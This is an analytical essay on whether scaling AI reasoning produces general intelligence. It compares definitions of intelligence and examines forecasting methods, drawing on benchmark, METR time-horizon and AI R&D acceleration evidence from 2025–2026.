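This is close to the experiment Reynolds wanted, at least for someone who thinks reasoning is one component of intelligence. The same model went from failing many games to solving nearly all of them when the change was mainly in what it could retain. More reasoning only partly made up for the weaker memory, and it took many more tokens. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter, probably because it no longer had to work out the same things again.

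The result also casts doubt on whether the benchmark's games isolate abstract reasoning, as ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* said they do. If they did, a change in memory settings should not have raised a score by 37 points.

Someone who thinks reasoning is the main driver can reply that Astra already had the ability to win and that the Standard harness kept erasing its work. If an experimenter wiped a chess player's thoughts after every move, bad results would not show that the player couldn't plan. OpenAI says it trains its models to use their retained reasoning, so the Standard harness tests them under unusual conditions. The remedy was also easy to apply, since the two settings OpenAI used in July were already part of its products.

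Astra built some of what it needed itself. In the Standard harness, it invented a compact notation for recording the state of each game. In another setup, where it could run code, it wrote its own maze solvers, planners and persistent notes. This is a small example of a strong reasoner making up for its own limitations, though people had provided the place to run the code and keep the notes.

Both sides read too much into the table. Scores with the Provider Adapter were so close to 100% that extra reasoning could barely raise them, so the flat column doesn't show that reasoning was unimportant. The harnesses may also differ in ways other than memory. If Astra really did no private reasoning at the "none" setting, preserving private reasoning can't explain its gain of 61.5 points there, and the fuller record of the game probably explains more of it.

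The result counts against a literal reading of the sufficiency claim, since the Provider Adapter's memory features were added separately. But if every remaining gap needs only a fix this simple, the result weakens the claim very little.

Claims published after Astra's launch follow the same pattern. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's own harness. The company is describing its own product, and a harness can help in ways other than memory. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the AI commentator Zvi calls the latest frontier model in *AI #197*. He found it more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and he still mostly uses Claude Opus 5.5. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that a stronger model can be worse at other things people need from it.

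Long-term memory may not improve this quickly. Games give clear feedback and developers can run them thousands of times, but testing what a system learns over a year in a job takes a year. ARC Prize says that it is not claiming Astra is AGI, and that its games lack the complexity of the real world. The games are also short enough that human testers attempted about nine in a 90-minute session, so a system could win every game without remembering any of them the next day.

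## Is there a general intelligence to scale toward?

Researchers have defined general intelligence in quite different ways, and some think it does not exist. Yet people who expect reasoning to grow into general intelligence, and those who think memory is still needed, often assume it is one definite thing. Whether a system is generally intelligent if it wins every game but forgets them all by the next day depends on the definition.

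### Intelligence as a sum over all environments

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the most precise definition of intelligence. It starts from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that receives an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for correctly guessing the number of heads. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice and change its guess.

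Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is never more than 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one has a weight of about a millionth. The weights favour agents that look for simple patterns first.

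Suppose there were only three environments:

| Environment | Program length | Weight | Chess specialist's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Maze | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.001** | **0.119** |

The specialist plays perfect chess but gets a far lower total. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very basic program that just keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards.

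The formula gives every agent one number that does not depend on how other agents perform, so it puts all agents on a single scale. But there is a single number only because the formula adds everything up, and two agents could have the same total while being good at completely different things. In the earlier comparison, Υ is like an economic index, not a temperature, and it does not support the cause claim.

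The weights are also partly arbitrary, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language where chess takes 2 bits, the coin game 4 and the maze 6, the specialist would score 0.25 and the learner 0.03. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the language can change the rankings, though they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the language is simple. No program can calculate K exactly, so researchers could only estimate an agent's score. People might not score especially well, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing the senses.

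### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some critics say the no-free-lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. According to the theorem, all learners do equally well on unseen examples when their performance is averaged over all possible problems.

Suppose a learner has to sort four emails into spam and not spam, and it has seen that the first three are spam. Two answer keys fit this, one in which the fourth email is spam and one in which it isn't. If both are equally likely, either guess about the fourth email has a 50% chance of being right, so expecting the pattern to continue works no better than expecting it to break.

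Wolpert, who proved an influential version of the no-free-lunch theorem in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) points out that this conclusion assumes every possible learning situation is equally probable.

Under that assumption, almost all datasets would be noise, with no pattern that would let a program compress them, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. The chance that a random string can be shortened by even 20 bits is at most about one in 500,000. Real datasets compress easily, and data from very different fields share some of the same simplicity. The researchers rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed for vision. The networks still favoured the correct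 labels over random ones.

A related theorem covers search methods, which look for the best solution to a problem. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe when all such methods perform equally well on average over a set of problems. The problems must be equally likely, and the set must include every version of each problem with its values shuffled. If one problem is to find the highest point on a map, the set must include every other arrangement of the same altitudes. Practical problems are unlikely to form such a set.

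Legg and Hutter avoid the No Free Lunch theorem because they do not weight all environments equally. But an uneven distribution of problems does not guarantee that one learner will be good at all of them. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) argues that showing that real problems are not uniformly distributed is not enough to choose a search algorithm. The learner's assumptions have to match the structure of the problems. Experiments on transfer between tasks are better evidence than the theorem of how much structure human tasks share.

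### Skill that training data can buy

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills over a stated range of tasks, and rejects measuring it by performance. His measure also accounts for how much the tasks differ from anything the system has met. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled.

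He argues that a developer can increase a program's skill by giving it more data. For example, a program could store millions of game situations, each with a good move, and in a new situation copy the move from the most similar one. With unlimited data, this program could play any video game very well, but it would never get better at handling anything truly unfamiliar.

Chollet compares this to OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2 and beat top players. Within days of the public being able to play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. By Chollet's standard, the model that Yang and colleagues trained on logic puzzles gained a skill. To judge its intelligence, we would have to know how few practice puzzles it needed to gain that skill.

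In 2019 Chollet thought that deep learning systems in general were much like the copying program. This now looks too pessimistic, given how well recent models have done on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. But that benchmark counts only the actions a model takes during a game, not its earlier training. People also bring knowledge from evolution and childhood, and nobody knows how to weigh that against trillions of tokens of text. Chollet proposes tests that rely only on knowledge people are probably born with, such as how objects behave, and says that systems with more built-in knowledge should not take them, a condition that a pretrained language model would have trouble meeting.

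He also argues that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. Scores on different athletic tests would correlate and so yield a general factor of physical fitness, but even a very fit person could not survive on Venus. Human minds have similar limits. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules. He therefore rejects the absolute scale of Legg and Hutter and thinks researchers should measure AI against the range of human tasks.

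### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 two prominent researchers argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He said people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is specialised and only seems general to us. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because people can't search through enough moves.

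Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that a general system can in principle learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. In this respect it resembles a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and he described both human brains and AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines. As for chess, he found it amazing that people had invented it with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

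LeCun and three co-authors answered this argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They say that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, its memory, time and attention are finite, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. In their view, what a system can learn efficiently matters, not what it could do with unlimited resources.

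Both arguments are too broad. A cheap laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, so this property can't be what makes a brain generally intelligent. Every physical system can solve only a tiny fraction of possible problems. A problem with 300 yes-or-no inputs has about 2 × 10^90 combinations of inputs, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If the answers followed no pattern, no physical system could store them all. This limit applies to people and to any AI that LeCun might build. His chess example is more informative, because it identifies a task that people do badly and another system does well.

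### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace the goal of AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to outperform people at anything people can do and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. They say their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they object to calling intelligence general and to using human performance as the standard.

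They argue for specialisation because resources are limited. A system that uses its parameters and computation for one task has less for others, and different tasks can require different values of the same parameters. They point to AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting protein structures because its developers built it for that purpose. They doubt that a system built both to predict protein structures and to fold laundry would beat a specialist at either.

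Experiments give this view some support. Yang and colleagues found that a model got worse at science when it later trained on mathematics, but not when it trained on mathematics first, so one network could hold both skills. Goldblum and colleagues note that one type of network, the transformer, now handles tasks that used to need separate designs. This history also seems to favour generality, but developers can use the same design to train many specialists, so here, as with Sutton's argument, a general method does not imply a general ability.

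The proposal is also closer to AGI than its name suggests, because a system that could learn any useful task would be general in how it learns, even if it became a specialist each time. Goldfeder and colleagues criticise OpenAI's definition because evaluators would have to test an ever-growing list of tasks, but measuring learning speed would also require choosing tasks. They also leave open what makes a task useful.

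### LeCun's case for world models

LeCun thinks intelligence depends on predicting the consequences of actions. A world model makes such predictions, so a system with one can try out a plan internally before acting. According to Kahn, LeCun believes language models have succeeded because language is easy. As evidence that the physical world is harder, LeCun points out that we still don't have domestic robots or fully self-driving cars.

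His company, AMI Labs, hopes to develop world models from video without predicting every pixel, because most of the detail in a scene is unpredictable and doesn't matter. If a glass falls off a table, it is useful to predict that it will break, but not where each splinter will land. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore favour models that predict a compact description of what happens next.

They also argue that models which write one token at a time become unreliable over long outputs. They cite a 2024 lecture in which LeCun gave the formula

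P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

where e is the chance of an error at each token and n is the number of tokens. With an error rate of 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right 37% of the time, and one of 12,000 tokens almost never. But the formula assumes that every error is fatal. Reasoning models can notice mistakes and go back, and they often reach correct answers after thousands of tokens. The argument is stronger for physical tasks, where a robot can't undo a broken glass.

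### Generality without intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose keeping generality and dropping intelligence as its explanation. They define a model's generality as

generality = expected value of f(t), for a task t drawn from Q

where f(t) is the model's score on a task and Q specifies how likely each task is. This has much the same form as the sum used by Legg and Hutter, except that the evaluator chooses the weights. They treat generality as a matter of multitask learning, in which a system learns many tasks together and benefits from what the tasks have in common.

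On one view, scores on different tasks can correlate because the tasks make overlapping demands, much as Thomson suggested, so a hidden trait called intelligence would add nothing to the explanation. This appeal to simplicity works only if assuming such a trait leads to no new predictions, but that assumption implies that skill gained on one task should transfer to unrelated ones. Training experiments have found only limited transfer, which favors the simpler explanation so far, though further evidence could still count against it.

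Dhar and colleagues also claim a mathematical advantage for testing on many tasks. They say that with n tasks and m questions per task, the error in estimating generality shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nm). This doesn't follow from their proof, which includes a separate error of about 1/√n from sampling only some of the possible tasks. With 100 tasks of 10,000 questions each, and ignoring constants, the claimed error is 0.001, but the error from sampling tasks is 0.1 on its own. Evaluators learn little about a model's grasp of law from 10,000 questions about chess. This mistake doesn't invalidate the definition, but evaluators who use it need many different tasks as well as many questions.

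### Which disagreements scaling could settle

Much of the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis is over the word "general". Both accept that finite systems specialise and that people can learn a remarkable range of skills. Calling that range "general" would not change what any AI system will be able to do. Whether a gigantic lookup table would be intelligent is also a question of definition. Legg and Hutter would say yes if it worked well enough, and Chollet would say no, but they could agree completely about its behaviour.

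The sufficiency claim is affected, however, because nobody can test it without saying which tasks general intelligence has to cover. Once someone has chosen the tasks, several disagreements lead to different predictions about larger models:

| Question | If scaling produces a general learner | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Can one model match specialists trained on the same budget? | The gap closes as models grow | Specialists keep their lead |
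| Do models learn new tasks more efficiently? | Larger models need fewer examples | Scores rise only on tasks like those in training |
| Is training on text and checkable problems enough? | Models also become reliable in the physical world | They remain unreliable there without a new kind of world model |

GPT-3 could pick up tasks from a few examples, which is early evidence for the general learner in the second row. But what it learned that way lasted only while the examples were in its context.

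The third prediction is the easiest to check. Goldfeder and colleagues mention a test proposed by Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make a cup of coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. If a robot run by a scaled-up language model could do this reliably, that would be strong evidence against LeCun's position. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the cause might be a poor world model, poor vision or a clumsy hand.

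## How does the answer change forecasts of AI?

If capability is a single quantity, a forecaster can predict when the coffee-making robot will arrive by measuring how fast capability is growing and estimating when there will be enough of it. If capability has separate components, the forecaster has to estimate when each component the robot needs will be good enough and take the latest date.

These methods can turn the same opinions into very different probabilities. Suppose a job needs five abilities, and each has a 50% chance of reaching the required level by 2030. If one underlying ability determines all five, either all of them will reach that level by then or none will, so the chance that AI can do the job by 2030 is 50%. If the five are independent, the chance is 0.5^5, or about 3%. Real abilities probably fall between these two cases, so two people can disagree about dates mainly because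 they disagree about the cause claim.

### Extending one index

An obvious way to forecast AI progress is to extend the trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so at that rate the best model should have reached about 168 by early November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174. That is roughly five months ahead of the trend, though they caution that it is one data point. Two more years at 14 points a year would take the highest score to about 202.

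This method works only while the growth rate holds, and the rate rose in 2024. The best models without reasoning training improved by only 6 points a year. Extending that trend from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130 in June 2024, gives a forecast of about 144 for November 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed that score in March 2025, and the actual record is 30 points higher. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024 and notes that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and RL. Developers had changed what they were scaling, which forecasters could not have predicted from the old trend.

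The forecaster also has to decide what a score of 202 would mean. The index is good at ranking models, but nobody has worked out what score would show that a model could run a hospital ward. Even the scores of existing models aren't settled. Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 166 or 167 in September, depending on the edition, and at 169 in November. Splitting the index by subject makes a larger difference. Lee gives Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. If a point means the same on both scales, Astra is about five months further along in mathematics than in software engineering.

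Anyone who treats AI progress as growth in a single quantity has to say which quantity, because the choice can completely change the forecast. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by pretraining loss. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that on OpenAI's own graph, GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. On the Epoch index, they are 27 points apart. At the end of 2025, a forecaster would have predicted near-stagnation by extending the trend in OpenAI's loss, but rapid progress by extending the trend in the index. The loss has since started falling again, beginning with GPT-5.3. The index was still the better guide in this case, because pretraining loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining.

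### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret because its unit is human working time. To calculate it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to how long the tasks take humans. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent's chance of success on the curve is 50%.

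In symbols, with t for the task's length and h for the horizon,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's own tasks, β averages about 0.6. A model with a horizon of 16 hours would then have these chances:

| Time the task takes a person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 97% |
| 2 hours | 86% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
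| 64 hours | 23% |

The length of task a model can handle depends heavily on the required reliability. On this curve, the model succeeds 80% of the time at a task length of about 3 hours, but 99% of the time only at lengths under five minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

In May 2026, METR added a result for Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. A strong model succeeds on most of even the longest tasks, so the curve crosses 50% at a length where there is little or no data. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and β is 0.6. The estimated horizon is then 26 hours for a model that completes 60% of them and 43 hours for one that completes 70%. A few lucky runs, or one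 badly designed task, could account for the difference.

The growth rate is uncertain too. METR (2026) revised its estimates in January and found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. In two years, a 16-hour horizon would grow to about five working weeks at the slower rate and more than two working years at the faster rate.

Growth could also slow as tasks get longer. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* argues that RL yields roughly one bit of information per attempted task, so a model learns very slowly from month-long projects. The worry is reasonable, but developers can run many attempts at once, and METR finds that when AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

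Forecasting automation takes more than a correct forecast of the horizon. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it times are new to the material, like freelancers on their first day. An employee who knows the project may need much less time. METR also found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of with automatic checks.

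### Levels and growth rates in other domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tested whether the trend in software also appeared in other domains. It estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks, using published scores and whatever evidence was available about how long the tasks take people.

| Domain | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics and software | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
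| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving system | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |

The levels differ greatly, but this is consistent with the single-quantity view. If computer use is 50 times behind software and both horizons double every four months, computer use will reach today's software level after 5.6 doublings, or just under two years. One underlying ability could produce this pattern if computer use simply requires more of it. Separate teams improving separate abilities at a similar pace could also produce it.

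Different growth rates are harder to reconcile with one ability. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months little more than doubles. A defender of the single-ability view could argue that self-driving converts the same ability into results less efficiently. But the growth rates should then still change together, so self-driving should have accelerated when progress on reasoning did in 2024. METR did not test this. Tesla's system is also a separate product running on a car's computer, so its slow progress is weak evidence about what a large language model could do.

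METR's evidence has other weaknesses. It had few benchmarks for tasks where AI can do only what takes a human seconds or minutes, and those tasks matter most for a component forecast. Benchmark designers also tend to pick tasks that are easy to score, which are the easiest to improve with RL. On some video benchmarks, longer videos were not reliably harder for the models, so a time horizon had no clear meaning. On one computer-use benchmark, 75% of the failures examined came from inaccurate mouse clicks, which better reasoning might not fix.

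### Erdil's case for a slower forecast

Ege Erdil argued for the component method in a 2025 podcast from Epoch AI, where he then worked. His colleague Matthew Barnett argued for faster progress. Both estimated how long it would take for economic growth to exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median estimate was about 35 years, and Barnett's was 10 to 15.

Erdil thinks people judge AI by the wrong abilities. We admire mathematics because few people are good at it, but mathematicians make up a tiny part of the economy. Most jobs need abilities so common that we hardly notice them, such as adjusting a plan when circumstances change or doing a simple task competently from start to finish. He groups these under "agency" and common sense, and saw much slower progress in them than in mathematics or programming.

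He connects this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy are often hard for machines, and vice versa. The usual explanation is that our ancestors evolved over millions of years to move and handle objects well, but not to play chess.

Erdil suggests guessing which abilities evolution has refined from how much people differ in them. Chess computers needed roughly a 100,000-fold improvement in computing and software to go from the level of a decent club player to that of a world champion. No such gap could exist between the most and least efficient human bodies, because evolution would have removed it. People vary widely at chess because evolution never optimised it, and a machine can pass them all quite quickly. Nearly everyone can assemble flat-pack furniture, which suggests a heavily optimised ability that will be hard for machines to match. Erdil admits that the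 rule has exceptions.

He also gives examples of models failing at simple choices. In one test, a model could pay $1 to open any of ten files, one of which held a password worth $3. Opening files until the password turns up costs $5.50 on average, so the best choice is to open none. Models usually started opening files anyway. The puzzle is short and needs no special knowledge, so Erdil doesn't blame memory. Models that could solve much harder exam problems seem to have failed to reason well in an ordinary setting.

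Erdil had no clear trend in agency to extend, so he made a broad guess based on how long evolution took. He expected the solution to come from a new method that developers would then scale, as happened with reasoning models, rather than from a larger version of an existing model.

### Barnett's reply and the evidence since

Barnett accepted that models did foolish things but thought Erdil was underrating their record. AI mastered game-playing in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s and mathematical reasoning in the middle of the decade. If only three or four such domains remain, AI could master the rest within 10 to 15 years. He added that the economic effects could arrive suddenly, because many jobs become automatable only when AI gains the last ability they require.

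Erdil replied that developers had increased computing power about a billionfold while AI mastered those domains, and could not sustain that growth. He also expected more obstacles to appear, because people notice that AI lacks an ability only after it has gained the earlier ones. This is a good objection to Barnett's count of three or four, but it is difficult to test because a supporter can always propose another hidden obstacle.

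Erdil said that a rapid, clear improvement in agency would change his mind, such as models learning to play unfamiliar games without a walkthrough. This year's steep rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores comes close to that. Its games are much shorter and simpler than the Pokémon games he had in mind, but the result should still shorten his forecast.

There are signs of longer planning too. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 coordinated over 1,000 copies of itself for eight days and produced a working operating system from an empty folder. This is a company's account of one experiment, on a task whose result a program can test. Still, in 2025 Barnett complained that an agent got stuck because it couldn't find the next-page button.

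Physical skill has also improved. On RoboDojo, where a model controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for Astra. Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's claim that the model improved even on robotics tasks it wasn't explicitly trained on. If that is right, it is some of the best evidence for the cause claim, because a general model gained a skill that should lag according to Moravec's paradox. However, Anthropic could have trained it on related tasks, and a simulated robot does no damage when it drops things. Some systems built specifically for robots still beat Fable 5.2.

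Specialised systems are also advancing. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That is impressive for a factory floor, but it still failed in one attempt out of 25.

Evidence since 2025 has strengthened Barnett's case more on how fast abilities improve than on whether they improve together. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, by an early tester of the model, describes the model as "almost" AGI for work on a computer, but finds that it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Defining AGI by computer work also leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one of many duties.

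### How one slow step limits the total

Partial automation often saves less time than people expect. Suppose AI does 80% of a job ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. A job that took 100 hours now takes 8 + 20 = 28 hours, so the whole is about 3.6 times faster. If AI did its share instantly, the job would still take 20 hours, so it can never be more than five times faster. In general, if AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor k,

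overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

| Share of the work sped up | Speed-up if that share is 10 times faster | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

This explains how models could improve enormously at reasoning while the economy changes slowly. It also shows where further progress would matter most. In the 80% example, doubling the speed of the neglected 20% makes the whole job 5.6 times faster, a larger speedup than making AI's share instant would give.

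The formula applies only if the work stays the same. A company might instead redesign a job to avoid the slow step, or do far more of the steps that have become faster. For example, a law firm that can draft contracts in seconds may offer many more of them. The ceiling of five applies to the old job, but not necessarily to what the firm could earn.

### Could reasoning build the missing components?

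People who expect rapid progress reply to the bottleneck argument that reasoning models, if they become good enough at AI research, could invent the memory, agency or physical skill they lack. AI research consists largely of programming, mathematics and experiments with measurable results, and reasoning models are good at these. The sufficiency claim would still be false as worded, but that would matter much less to a forecaster, because reasoning would have produced general intelligence indirectly.

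The best 2026 evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on the company's own version of the Epoch index were growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its rough estimate was that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

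Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* considers a simple extrapolation of these findings, which gives less than a year until full recursive self-improvement (RSI), where AI systems design their successors without human help. Zvi notes that the result surprised well-informed people. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

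But the evidence supports the direct part of the argument much better than the indirect part. METR warns that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. We would expect faster progress on such tasks if AI were speeding up work on the abilities it already has, so this progress does not show that AI is inventing the missing ones. Staff also told METR that they mainly use the models as assistants. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

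The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. METR's wider range is 1.3 to 3 times. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Part of the estimate comes from unreleased models, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

Bottlenecks may already be visible inside the company. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, yet the company's progress only roughly doubled. The two figures would be consistent if about half of the work that sets the pace had become 12 times faster and the rest had not changed. This is only an illustration, because METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, and the first figure is relative to working without AI while the second is relative to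 the company's earlier pace. One likely bottleneck is running experiments, which takes computing time however quickly someone writes the code.

Progress keeps accelerating only if AI speeds up research by more than the work grows from one generation of models to the next. Suppose each generation makes research 1.5 times faster, and the next requires 1.2 times as much work. Each generation then takes 1.2/1.5, or 0.8, times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, any number of generations will take less than 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months in total. If each generation requires twice as much work as the last, it takes a third longer, and progress slows down.

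METR's result suggests that Anthropic is currently closer to the first case, at least on tasks that are easy to check. METR saw no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in this view, which had changed several times during the assessment. Components that need slow feedback from the world are the most likely exceptions, since a year-long test of memory takes a year however fast the researcher works.

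### What would separate the forecasts by late 2028

A higher index score will not settle the matter, because both methods allow for it. These observations would be more informative:

| Observation | If one ability drives progress | If components improve separately |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for mathematics, software and other subjects | They speed up and slow down together | Their growth rates change independently |
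| Robot tasks with no related training | General models keep improving and overtake specialists | Gains mostly follow robot-specific training |
| New tests of neglected skills | The index predicts scores on the first attempt | Top models do unexpectedly badly until developers work on the skill |
| Jobs that build on months of experience | Reliability rises along with the index | It stays low until developers add better memory |
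| Faster AI research | Progress also speeds up on messy tasks that are hard to score | The acceleration is largely confined to checkable tasks |

The indirect route would make the fourth row harder to interpret. If AI researchers invented a better memory in 2027, reliability would rise soon after the index did, even though the abilities were separate. Outsiders would need to know what changed in the model to tell the difference. Anthropic's redactions show that this information may be hard to get.
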